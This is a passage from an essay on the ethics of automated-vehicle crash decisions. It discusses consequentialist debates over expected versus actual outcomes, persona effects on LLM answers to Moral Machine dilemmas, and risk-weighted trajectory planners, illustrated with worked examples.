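Automated vehicles can send each other their plans, which sensors cannot detect. If one vehicle broadcasts that it will move right, and its software keeps to that plan, the other can move left without predicting what the first will do. This doesn't help with a human bus driver who has just noticed that he is in the wrong lane, because he has no plan to send.

Predicting him may also mean predicting how he will react to the vehicle. Stenseke describes a method in which an agent simulates the other party's decision, including the other party's simulation of the agent, down to a fixed depth. With four models of the other party at each of four levels, the agent has to solve 256 planning problems, each of them PSPACE-complete. The deeper levels may not be worth computing, because in experiments Stenseke cites, computer agents playing rock-paper-scissors and negotiation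 games gained no notable advantage from going beyond the second level.

Even unlimited computing power would leave another difficulty. Stenseke cites Foster and Young, who showed that in some games, players who are uncertain about each other's goals cannot act optimally on their beliefs while also holding correct beliefs. On the bridge, the vehicle may correctly predict that the bus will keep drifting, but swerving into the lane the bus has left could startle the bus driver into steering back, which would make the prediction wrong.

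### Do language models notice what is missing?

A language model has learned a great deal of general knowledge about buses, schools and rush hours from its training text. It might recognise that a dilemma leaves out an important fact, and ask for it or make a sensible estimate. It might also invent a number and treat it as a given fact.

In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), Kim, Kwon and colleagues gave 10,000 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, models released in 2023 and 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. Before each dilemma they could assign the model a persona, for example by telling it that it was a progressive person or had a PhD. They compared the models' preferences with those of people from the same groups.

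Without a persona, GPT-4o came closest to the human answers. Political personas changed its choices most. It tended to save people of higher social status when given a conservative persona and people of lower status when given a progressive one. No group of human participants reversed any of the nine preferences that Kim and colleagues compared. Around a fifth of the preferences that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed across personas went against the human ones.

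A persona contains no information about the road or the people on it, so these shifts are a reason not to let such a model choose whom to endanger. But the experiment did not measure how the models handle missing facts, because each dilemma specified the two groups to choose between. Kim and colleagues also selected the models partly because they usually gave a clear answer when offered two options. A model that often said it needed more information would have done badly by that standard.

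Researchers could test for missing facts by presenting the bridge case without the number of people on the bus and recording whether the model's reply contains a request for the number, an assumption about it, or only a choice. They could then supply the number, once as 3 and once as 40, and see whether the choice changes. A request would not always be the best response, because there is nobody to ask when a vehicle is about to crash. A better answer might be that the choice depends on whether the bus carries more than about thirty people, along with what to do if nobody can find out.

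## Is an outcome-based rule still right for an agent that cannot compute it?

Even with better sensors and faster computers, an automated vehicle will face some crashes in which it cannot work out which option would kill the fewest people. Perhaps the rule is still right and the vehicle falls short of it, or perhaps a rule that nobody can follow cannot determine what anyone ought to do. Philosophers have debated this question for decades, mostly about people rather than machines. They disagree about objective consequentialism, the view that an agent ought to do whatever will actually have the best consequences, whether or not the agent can tell what that is.

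### Beating a chess champion

In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) argued that people usually cannot do what objective consequentialism requires, which is to produce the best consequences. She compared this to beating the chess champion Anatoly Karpov. She can make each of many series of moves, and at least one series would beat him, but she cannot beat him because she doesn't know which. Choosing the actions with the best consequences is usually even harder. She then appealed to the principle that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If people cannot produce the best consequences, then objective consequentialism is false because it says they have a duty to do so.

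The answer depends largely on what "can" means. Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, doubted that people are typically unable to produce the best consequences. His example was a safe whose ten-digit combination you don't know. You can dial any ten digits, including the right ones, and dialling those would open the safe, so in a sense you can open it.

Andrić (2016) argues in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that "Ought" Implies "Can"?* that that sense is too generous, using an example from the philosopher Eric Wiland. Anyone with a keyboard can type the letters that make up an article explaining how to cure AIDS. If that made people able to write the article, they would all have a duty to write it, and nobody thinks they do.

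Andrić still rejects Howard-Snyder's conclusion. He argues that objective consequentialism states what makes an act obligatory and is not meant as an instruction to follow. If something important depends on the chess game, the player's duty is to make certain moves, such as moving a particular pawn. They are her duty because they would win, and she can make them even though she cannot identify them. In the same way, if hitting the bus would in fact kill the fewest people, then doing so is right, and the vehicle can steer into it.

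Other moral theories need this defence too. Suppose a woman opens a door and hurts someone behind it, though she had no reason to expect anyone there. Andrić points out that a theory based on rights can hold that she ought not to have opened the door, since she was able to leave it shut.

The defence removes the contradiction, but the chess player still doesn't know what to play. Andrić treats this as a separate objection, and in a footnote he calls it ultimately fatal to objective consequentialism. Qizilbash (1999) had also rejected the theory in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment*, although he thought Howard-Snyder underrated the defence that limits the theory to acts people can perform.

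### Standards and methods

Many consequentialists accept that people cannot apply their principle directly but deny that this counts against it. In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales distinguished an account of what makes an action right, whether or not the agent can tell (a criterion of rightness), from a method for choosing what to do (a decision procedure). For example, the best investment is the one that will gain the most, but investors cannot identify it in advance, so they need a method such as spreading money over many companies. An investor who uses this method can still accept that definition of the best investment.

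Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a committed consequentialist should not always decide by weighing consequences. Someone who added up the benefits before every kindness would be a poor friend, and might do less good than a person who acted out of affection. In 1981, R. M. Hare described two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, people use all the facts they can get to work out which principles are best to live by. At the intuitive level, they follow those principles without re-examining them each time. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and speed of thought, who would need only the critical level.

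The archangel could safely decide by calculating consequences because it had both speed and knowledge. An automated vehicle calculates much faster than a human driver, but on the bridge it knows little more than a driver would. Calculating can even make the outcome worse. Winfield and colleagues' rescue robot kept recalculating and changing direction, and it saved fewer of the other robots than it would probably have saved by picking one at random and sticking with it, so anyone who cares only about the number saved should prefer the random pick.

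### The drug that is certain not to be best

The distinction between criterion and procedure is harder to maintain in a case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (Feldman 2006) gives a version with numbers. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for her patient John. Drug B will certainly cure him, but with some uncomfortable side effects. In Jackson's version, it only relieves the condition. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him with no side effects and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

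| Treatment | Possible values | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0 |
| B | +75 | 75 |
| C | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| Nothing | −50 | −50 |

Most people think Jill should prescribe B. But B is certainly not the best treatment, because one of A and C would leave John better off. On these values, she would have to be more than 87.5% sure that A was the cure before prescribing it.

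Ignorance usually leaves people unsure whether an action is right, but if actual outcomes are the criterion, Jill knows that B is wrong and should prescribe it anyway. A vehicle could be in the same position if braking would certainly kill one person, while swerving would kill nobody on one side of the road and ten people on the other, and parked vans hid which side was which. Braking would certainly not save the most lives, but it would be the only sensible choice because swerving would kill five people on average.

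Because of cases like this, many consequentialists now hold instead that the right action is the one with the best expected outcome given the agent's evidence, which makes B right. It also seems wrong for luck to determine whether an action is right. Feldman quotes Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies, who argue that a doctor who gambles on a dangerous drug and happens to cure the patient has still acted wrongly, because he exposed the patient to an unnecessary risk of death.

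There is also a case for judging acts by their actual outcomes. If a colleague who knows which drug is which told Jill that she ought to prescribe A, Jill would take this as the answer to her own question, which was about what would be best for John, not what her evidence supported. Defenders of this view can add that prescribing B is wrong but blameless, as Mark Timmons does in a textbook that Feldman discusses.

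The dispute hardly affects how to design a vehicle, since both sides would have it brake. It matters more after a crash, when people ask whether the vehicle did the wrong thing or did the right thing and had bad luck.

### Are expected outcomes any easier to find?

Consequentialists turned to expected outcomes partly to give people something they could calculate, but Feldman objects that people cannot calculate these either. To find the treatment that is actually best, Jill needs to know her options, the consequences of each and how good those consequences are. Finding the one with the best expected outcome requires the value and probability of every possible outcome of each option, which she must then use to calculate each option's expected value.

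Feldman works through what this would involve. He found a website listing at least 24,000 drugs available on prescription in the United States. If Jill can also combine any two, she has another 288 million options, before considering the dose. Feldman defines an outcome as a complete way the world might go, so each option has at least thousands of outcomes. In one, John loses his aspirin, takes Tylenol instead, feels much better by morning, and he and his wife conceive a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill has no idea how probable this is on her evidence. Asking only for her personal opinion of the probability would not help, because she has never thought about it and has none.

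J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, had already accepted in 1973 that people often cannot put numbers on probabilities. He thought imprecise methods would have to do, and that people might sometimes have to toss a penny. Feldman replies that if guesses are good enough, people can simply guess which action will actually turn out best, so the move to expected outcomes achieves nothing.

But the two kinds of guess lead to different prescriptions. If Jill guesses which drug will work best, she picks A or C and has an even chance of killing John. If she roughly estimates expected value, she picks B, and she would still pick it if her figures were far off. With even odds and her other values unchanged, A would beat B only if she gave John's death a value above +50. So a rough estimate of expected value is a useful guide here, even though she could never complete the full calculation.

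Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, also identifies a mistake in the full calculation, where Feldman assumes that to compare two actions, a person must work out the expected value of each. The person needs to know only which is higher, much as someone can tell which of two buckets is heavier without knowing what either weighs. Outcomes that are equally likely under both actions drop out of the comparison, so a vehicle comparing a head-on crash with leaving the bridge can ignore nearly everything else that might happen that day.

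Feldman allows that calculating makes sense when the options are few, someone has recorded how often each outcome occurs, and there is no hurry. In other cases he suggests asking an expert, following conventional morality, or tossing a coin if the stakes are small. A vehicle about to crash has few options, but it has no time and lacks many of the facts. Its designers have months to work and databases of past crashes, so Feldman's objection has much less force against calculations they do in advance.

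Feldman also denies that an agent avoids blame by choosing whatever has the best expected outcome. A drunk doctor who hands over the first free sample in his drawer may pick the right drug by luck and still deserve blame, while a careful doctor who picks the wrong one because solar radiation has disturbed his calculator deserves none. If Feldman is right, people deciding whether to blame a vehicle's designers need to know how carefully the designers worked, as well as whether the vehicle chose well.

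### Consequences that never end

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are ignorant of nearly all the consequences of what they do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument. Some acts, such as killing someone or having a child, affect which people will exist in future, and many seemingly trivial acts lead to such acts. The people who come to exist then do things that have further effects, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total. If rightness depends on the total, nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since people obviously can tell, the argument goes, consequentialism must be false.

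Greaves accepts much of this for actual outcomes. She replies to some consequentialists' hope that an act's effects die away like ripples on a pond with the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which sperm fertilises an egg, and so which child they conceive.

The distant effects also don't cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the numbers of good and bad effects will differ by about 80 on average, and this gap grows with the number of effects. It could easily outweigh the benefit to the old lady.

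For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. If a person gives the two stories equal probability, they cancel exactly when she compares expected outcomes, and only the foreseeable effects remain. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Greaves's answer requires some version of the principle of indifference, under which people should give possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, which produces contradictions when applied without restriction. For example, the probability that an unseen book is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are ten separate colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because statisticians rely on one when they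 interpret medical trials, and nobody refuses treatment for that reason.

She thinks another kind of cluelessness is a real problem. It arises when there are reasons to expect one act to have better long-term effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way of weighing them. Her example is giving money to a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population for decades. Whether that is good or bad depends on complicated arguments about overpopulation, and the effect may be larger than the benefit to the children. No matching story about *not* giving cancels it out. She calls this complex cluelessness. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.)

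The vehicle's choice in a crash lasting seconds is mostly like helping the old lady. Hitting the bus or leaving the bridge will change who is alive in two hundred years. The vehicle has no evidence about which choice would lead to the better future, but it does have evidence about the people on the bridge. One reply in the MIT notes is that a life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

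A small part of the harder problem remains, because saving ten people affects the size of the population, just as distributing bednets does. "Save the most lives" avoids this problem only because it counts nothing but deaths. A consequentialist who counts everything has to admit that saving more people could be worse if there are already too many, though few engineers would program a car on that assumption.

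Designers face complex cluelessness in a more serious form. Bonnefon and colleagues found people much less willing to buy an automated vehicle if the government required such vehicles to minimise casualties. If the vehicles are safer than human drivers, such a rule might save a few people in rare dilemmas but lose many more by keeping people in ordinary cars. Without the rule, the public might turn against vehicles that protect their passengers at everyone else's expense. Both effects are plausible, and their sizes are hard to compare.

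### Choosing for a thousand crashes at once

A designer chooses a policy that the vehicle will apply in many situations the designer never sees. The outcomes of such a policy can be easier to predict than those of a single action. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) argues against Lenman, on statistical grounds, that people can have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if they cannot trace the consequences of each action.

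The bus on the bridge is as likely to carry 1 person as 49. Over 1,000 such crashes, always hitting the bus leads to 800 expected deaths, and always leaving the bridge leads to 900. Hitting the bus is the better policy, although it is the worse choice in about half the crashes. The designer needs only the average number of passengers, which a bus company could supply.

Thinking about policies also makes Jackson's case less puzzling. Suppose a hospital must program a dispensing machine for 1,000 patients like John, and A is as likely to cure as to kill each patient, independently of the others. Giving everyone B cures them all, with side effects, for a total value of 75,000, while giving everyone A kills about 500 people and has a total value of about zero. Giving everyone B is almost certain to turn out better than giving everyone A or everyone C, as well as being better in expectation.

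A strict believer in actual outcomes will point out that a better program would list the right drug for every patient. The hospital's programmers could type that list only by guessing, with a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of getting it right, which is the sense in which anyone can open Carlson's safe. If "can" means more than that, as Andrić's example of the AIDS article suggests, the programmers cannot write the list, and the best they can do is give everyone B.

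This relies on each patient's case being independent of the others. If A were fatal to everyone, a hospital that always gave it would kill all 1,000. Vehicles that run the same software are closer to this situation, because they share any mistake in it, whereas human drivers make many different mistakes. A designer may know the average for past crashes and still be wrong about the next thousand. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has examined how cautious designers of automated vehicles should be with other people's lives.

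### May a designer program what a driver may not do?

*Getting machines to do your dirty work* (Francis and Karhu, 2023) argues against the Reduction to Acts Thesis, the intuitive idea that people may program a machine to do something only if a person in its place would be allowed to do it. In the paper's view, today's machines are not moral agents. A machine "ought" to do something only in the sense in which a toaster ought to toast bread, so the moral questions concern the people who program it. Those people give the machine a disposition, which it may act on many times or never.

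A disposition can have effects of its own if other people know about it. Francis and Karhu imagine a police force whose robots respond to any kidnapping by killing everyone present, including the hostages. If would-be kidnappers know this, there will probably be no kidnappings. Programming the robots this way may then be permissible, although an officer would be wrong to order such an attack during a real kidnapping.

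On the road, the same reasoning could support vehicles that do not brake for people who step out in front of them on purpose. But it justifies programming this wrongful act only if doing so deters nearly everyone from stepping out. Small children and people looking at their phones would still do so, and a vehicle could rarely tell them apart from people doing it on purpose.

Their other argument depends on what the programmer does not know. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have blood types A, B and AB, and all have the same disease. It will develop into one of three stages, all equally likely. A single drug, which the medical robot must give to all of them or none, reverses who lives and who dies:

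| Stage of the disease | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle die | Ali dies |
| B | Ali and Annabelle die | Bianca dies |
| AB | Ali and Bianca die | Annabelle dies |

If the operator already knows that the disease has reached stage A, giving the drug means killing Ali, who would have been fine, to save the other two. Most people think this is wrong. But if the operator must program the robot before the disease develops and cannot change the program later, the drug lowers each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. Programming the robot to give it then seems permissible, even though the robot will later kill one patient to save two, which the operator would not have been allowed to do knowing the stage.

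One objection is that the operator already knows enough to see that giving the drug is wrong. Whatever stage the disease reaches, giving the drug will kill one person to save two, and if that is wrong at every stage, it should be wrong now. Francis and Karhu reply by splitting the drug into three, one for each patient. Giving Ali his own drug halves his risk of death and affects nobody else, so it is surely permissible, just as an operation with a 1/3 risk of death would be for a patient whose cancer carried a 2/3 risk. The same is true of the other two patients, and giving all three drugs has the same result as giving the single one.

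This is a good argument, but it is aimed at people who think it wrong to kill Ali when the facts are known. Utilitarians don't think so, as Francis and Karhu note, and neither would anyone who wants only to save the most lives. Neither group sees a conflict between the program and the act. The argument matters because it gives everyone else a reason to accept a machine that minimises deaths, even if they would not accept a driver who did the same.

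Johann Frick has proposed a test that would block it. Under this test, a procedure whose stages are each carried out by a person, or by a machine acting for one, is permissible only if every stage can be justified to each person at the time. The robot fails the test when it gives the drug to all three patients and kills Ali. Francis and Karhu answer that nobody is acting at that moment, so there is nothing to justify. They also argue that Frick's supporting example, a machine that picks ten children by lottery for lethal experiments, would be wrong even without the test. This weakens the case for the test but doesn't refute the test itself.

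The argument also works only if nobody can override the program. Otherwise, the operator would have to stop the robot as soon as the stage was known. Vehicles meet this condition better than hospital robots, because nobody could step in during a two-second crash. The manufacturer can still update the software between crashes, but it doesn't know then who the next victims will be.

Francis and Karhu reject an easier argument for the same conclusion. Talbot and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a programmer may ignore people's rights in situations a vehicle will almost never face. Francis and Karhu reply that this might work for one vehicle with a 0.01% chance of facing such a situation, but if a company sells 100,000 of them, the chance that none will ever face one is about 0.0045%.

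Their own argument is also harder to apply to traffic because the three patients face equal risks and road users do not. Suppose a vehicle must either kill five people or swerve and kill one. For someone equally likely to be any of the six, a policy of swerving cuts the risk of death in such a crash from 5/6 to 1/6. The policy also benefits anyone else who is more likely to be among the five than to be the one. But a person who always walks alone is never among the five, so the policy only adds to their danger. The same may be true of a motorcyclist if vehicles steer away from buses and towards single riders. The designer can tell in advance that the policy is against these people's interests, even without knowing their names.

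Even a policy that benefits everyone may be wrong. Francis and Karhu cite an example from Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill in which a town fits its ambulances with automatic brakes that nobody can override. The brakes do not stop an ambulance for a pedestrian if more patients on board would die because it stopped. This might make everyone in the town safer, but most people would still object to ambulances that run pedestrians over. Francis and Karhu take no position on how far the argument extends. They claim only that a policy has *some* justification if it is in everyone's interest beforehand. A designer would still have to decide whether that is enough to let a vehicle kill someone.

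## Can a vehicle minimise expected harm instead of counting deaths?

A rule for swerving determines who dies in a kind of crash that almost never happens. Ordinary driving also distributes risk among people, but in much smaller amounts. When a vehicle gives a cyclist an extra half-metre, it moves closer to oncoming traffic and shifts some of the cyclist's risk to its own passenger and the oncoming drivers.

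Several teams of engineers have designed planners to minimise expected harm, so the planners can compare two manoeuvres even when both will probably hurt nobody. An expert group advising the European Commission has recommended a similar approach, and treats dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk.

### Four steps and a cap

Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner around their harm model. It repeats four steps throughout a journey:

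1. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one imposes on every road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, using requirements such as a limit on risk, and keeps only those in the highest level that contains any.
3. It gives each remaining trajectory a cost.
4. It carries out one time step of the cheapest trajectory, then plans again.

A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of positions around it. From this the planner calculates p, the probability of a collision at each moment, and multiplies it by H, the harm on a scale from 0 to 1. A road user's risk on a trajectory is the highest value of p × H. Geisslinger and colleagues use the highest value because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. A trajectory that stays close to a cyclist for several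 seconds therefore scores the same as one that comes equally close for an instant.

They call the limit in step 2 the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed it and staying behind them would not, the vehicle stays behind, even if it is running late. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner may still choose one, but it then compares them only on risk, not on comfort or travel time.

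Geisslinger and colleagues do not say how high the cap should be. They suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication, but think people will widely accept automated vehicles only if they are much safer than human drivers. Speed limits already set such a cap implicitly, since they allow some danger in exchange for mobility.

### What goes into the cost

For a valid trajectory, the cost is the sum of a risk cost, a comfort cost and a mobility cost, which rises with delay. The risk cost is

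J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where each w is a weight that somebody has to choose.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J_B | The average risk across all road users |
| J_E | The average difference in risk between any two road users |
| J_M | The greatest harm that any road user could suffer, however unlikely, raised to the power γ |
| J_R | The part of the risk that falls on people who are responsible for it |

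J_B is the consequentialist part. The number of road users is the same for every trajectory, so the lowest average is also the lowest total. The planner doesn't need the number of people on a bus, but only because the model counts the bus as one road user however many people it carries.

J_M follows the principle of protecting whoever could end up worst off. Because it leaves out probability, a remote chance of a severe crash could outweigh everything else. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, reduces this effect because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller.

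J_R reduces the weight of a person's risk by a share r, which ranges from 0 to just under 1. To set r, the planner works out the area each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. A road user bears some responsibility for a collision outside that area. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear a little because their vehicles' mass endangers others, and a driver who runs into the car in front bears more. How much each violation should count remains open. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the software will miss some excuses, such as a pedestrian running into the road to escape an attacker.

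Subtracting J_R should never lead the planner to increase a guilty person's risk when doing so protects no one else. This requires J_R to be an average, like J_B, but the preprint's formula makes it a plain sum. With a sum and two road users, any r above 0.5 would outweigh the person's share of J_B, and the planner would favour increasing their risk. The calculations below use an average.

### Two paths past a pedestrian

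Suppose a vehicle with one passenger can take either of two paths past a pedestrian. The numbers are invented.

| | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the pedestrian | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
| Difference in risk (J_E) | 0.009 | 0 |
| J_B + J_E with equal weights | 0.0145 | 0.006 |

Path 1 has the lower average risk, but path 2 spreads the risk more equally. With equal weights on average risk and equality, the planner takes path 2, which raises the total expected harm from 0.011 to 0.012. It would take path 1 only if average risk counted more than 18 times as much as equality, because path 1 is better by 0.0005 on average risk and worse by 0.009 on equality.

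Other parts of the planner can change this. A cap of 0.008 on each person's risk would exclude path 1 before the planner calculated any costs. If the pedestrian had stepped out illegally and r were 0.5, the planner would need to weight average risk only six times as heavily as equality to choose path 1.

The greatest-harm term is the hardest to set, because changing γ from 9 to 10 can reverse the choice of path, and it is hard to imagine a moral argument for one value over the other. Suppose the worst possible collision has a harm of 0.2 on path 1, where the vehicle would be moving slowly, and 0.6 on path 2. With γ at 1, these figures outweigh the others and path 1 is chosen. With all three weights equal and γ at 9, path 1 is still chosen because it has the lower score, 0.0145 against 0.0161. With γ at 10, path 2 has the lower score, 0.0120 against 0.0145.

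Including equality can also make the planner choose a path that is worse for everyone. Suppose that path 2 is blocked and the only alternative to path 1 puts a risk of 0.012 on each person. If the planner considers only average risk and equality, and weights them equally, this alternative has a cost of 0.012, so the planner chooses it over path 1, which has a cost of 0.0145. Yet the alternative is more dangerous for the pedestrian and twelve times as dangerous for the passenger. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Designers can avoid the problem by giving equality at most half the weight of average risk. Then, leaving responsibility aside, increasing somebody's risk can never lower the cost, however many road users there are.

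### How the planner did in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight and ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from recorded traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

The comparison covered the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most of the others were close to zero. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical and selfish planners exposed their own vehicles to about the same risk, but the ethical planner put much less risk on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

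The simulated accidents gave weaker support because total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They also left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the vehicle, so the test did not evaluate one of the most contentious parts of the design. Because none of the three planners minimised average risk alone, the comparison shows that considering other people's risk helps, but not whether the equality or greatest-harm term adds anything.

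Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo also criticised the planner in 2023. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that some of the principles had been taken out of context and could directly oppose each other. The two paths show that the second objection is correct. Geisslinger and colleagues' paper contains a partial answer, which is that no single principle is enough and that society should settle the weights. That is reasonable, but a weighted sum needs exact numbers, and people who agree that both safety and fairness matter may have no view on whether the ratio should be 2 or 18.

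The objection about context applies best to the greatest-harm term, which goes back to John Rawls's work on the basic institutions of a society. People live under those institutions their whole lives, so a principle for choosing them may be a poor guide to the next few seconds of driving.

### A separate rule for dilemmas

De Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, proposed a planner that pursues ordinary driving goals until it detects that every available action leads to a collision. It then estimates the harm to each road user and applies the utilitarian, Rawlsian or egalitarian rule its designers have chosen.

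In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) combined these rules with their ethical valence theory, which gives every road user a claim to safety. The worse the injury a person faces, the stronger their claim. A valence is an extra weight on that claim, meant to reflect what the public finds acceptable, such as special protection for children.

- The utilitarian rule minimises the weighted sum of everyone's expected harm.
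- The Rawlsian rule minimises the largest weighted expected harm, provided that everyone else's stays below a danger threshold. The vehicle must also keep to the traffic code and may not endanger people who had no part in the situation, for example by driving onto the pavement.
- The egalitarian rule multiplies each person's weighted expected harm by a measure of inequality before adding up the results, so a very uneven distribution becomes expensive.

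De Moura and colleagues note that the three can produce different behaviour in the same dilemma. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers, using equal valences, a danger threshold of 0.4, and the squared distance from the average harm as the measure of inequality.

| Action | Passenger's expected harm | Pedestrian's expected harm | Total | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
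| Brake | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Utilitarian |
| Brake and steer left | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Rawlsian |
| Brake and steer right | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | Egalitarian |

The egalitarian rule levels down here, because steering left would be better for both people. This happens whenever the rule picks a perfectly equal option over one whose largest harm is smaller. If everyone faces a harm of 0.55 under the equal option and nobody faces more than 0.5 under the other, everyone is worse off under the equal option.

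Valences can matter as much as the choice of rule. If the pedestrian's claim counted double, braking would score 1.4 under the utilitarian rule and steering left 1.3, so the utilitarian vehicle would steer left too. The valences therefore need their own justification. In their 2020 simulation, Evans and colleagues ranked young pedestrians highest and adults in vehicles lowest, based partly on the Moral Machine results. Germany's ethics commission would reject any ranking by age. By 2023, Evans and colleagues were warning designers not to confuse valences with popularity, and suggested vulnerability, fairness and liability as better grounds.

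In the 2020 simulation, one rule made the vehicle hit a young pedestrian at 15 m/s but a wall at 7.5 m/s. The opposite rule, which Evans and colleagues call threshold egoism, reversed both choices. It protects the passengers unless someone with a higher valence would face a severe risk. The vehicle therefore hit the wall at 15 m/s, when the pedestrian's injuries would have been severe, and hit the pedestrian at 7.5 m/s, when they would not have been, to spare its passengers.

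A separate mode for dilemmas keeps ethical rules from interfering with everyday driving. But the vehicle has to detect that it is in a dilemma, and real crashes are rarely certain. A planner that switches modes only when every action would end in a collision may never switch if one action offers a 2% chance of escape. The 2023 version reduces this problem by also using valences in normal driving, so the vehicle keeps further away from people with stronger claims.

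### Risk from the other driver's seat

A vehicle with good sensors may be able to determine that it can safely overtake a car and cut in ahead of it, but the car's driver, who has just lost sight of the vehicle in a blind spot, doesn't know the manoeuvre is safe. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that planners such as Geisslinger's don't account for this because they estimate risk only from the vehicle's own viewpoint.

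Geisslinger's planner uses a harm model that assigns more harm to a car than to the bus it hits, and has a separate curve for pedestrians and cyclists. The criticism that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party therefore seems unfair. The criticism about uncertainty is sound, because the planner accounts for the vehicle's uncertainty about other people but not for their uncertainty about the vehicle.

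Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner can minimise risk as its own vehicle estimates it (egoistic), as other road users would estimate it (altruistic), or as the average of the two (collective). They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 were at lane merges and 65 came from recorded traffic on an American highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the others, to cover low, moderate and high assumed uncertainty among other road users.

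Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner lowered the risk cost for every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3% and raised its own vehicle's by 7.5 to 8.7%. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put its own vehicle in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer than the collective planner did.

The collective planner hardly slowed the vehicle. At the T-junctions, the vehicle covered about 52 metres on average with either the egoistic or the collective planner. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when it assumed other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a wider gap when it assumed they could not.

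These percentages measure the quantity the planner was minimising, not injuries. A planner that includes other people's risk in its sum is likely to reduce that risk, so the more informative result is how little the vehicle gave up to do so.

The researchers also set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, multiplying the spread of the vehicle's predicted positions by a factor. They used the same factor for everyone in a scenario, so a driver with the vehicle in a blind spot was no more uncertain than one looking straight at it. They explain that models of how other people predict an automated vehicle are still at an early stage. The simulated drivers did not react either, so they could not change lanes into a vehicle in their blind spot, which is what makes a blind spot dangerous on a real road.

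### How people share out risk

Bonnefon and colleagues found that people were reluctant to buy vehicles that might sacrifice them, but every option in their surveys meant certain death for somebody. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked what people want when a crash is possible but not certain.

Participants in Germany saw a picture of an automated vehicle driving between two other road users, and moved it left or right through 99 positions. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The middle position made a crash least likely, and moving towards one road user made hitting that one more likely. Each participant judged one of 29 situations. Of 4,104 people, only the 1,807 who answered two comprehension questions correctly could complete the survey, so the final sample may represent the country less well than the original one.

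On average, people moved the vehicle towards the car with fewer people in it, and further as the imbalance grew. By the regression estimates, they moved it about eight or nine positions further at a ratio of five to one than at one to one. If they had wanted only to avoid crashes, they would have left it in the middle. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant. The cyclist's fragility cannot explain this, since any collision was fatal to everyone. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists may deserve the extra room because they put other people in less danger.

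The results were much the same when participants imagined themselves inside the automated vehicle, and they accepted a higher risk of dying to protect a larger group. In a follow-up, 50 of 57 people correctly identified the position that was safest for them, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

Participants may even have given the car carrying five more room than "save the most lives" requires. With one person in the automated vehicle, a collision with that car would kill six, and a collision with a car carrying one would kill two. The ratio of deaths is then 3:1, rather than 5:1 with an empty vehicle, so a planner that minimised expected deaths would stay closer to the middle. Participants did not significantly change their choices when the vehicle was occupied.

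Krügel and Uhl conclude that the social dilemma may be less severe when people think about risk. This is plausible, but it is easy to accept a slightly higher chance of a very unlikely crash in a survey, where nobody has to buy the vehicle or ride in it. Their participants also knew how many people were in each car. A planner that followed their preferences would need to know this too, whereas Geisslinger's planner avoids the need by counting road users.

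### Whose attitude to risk?
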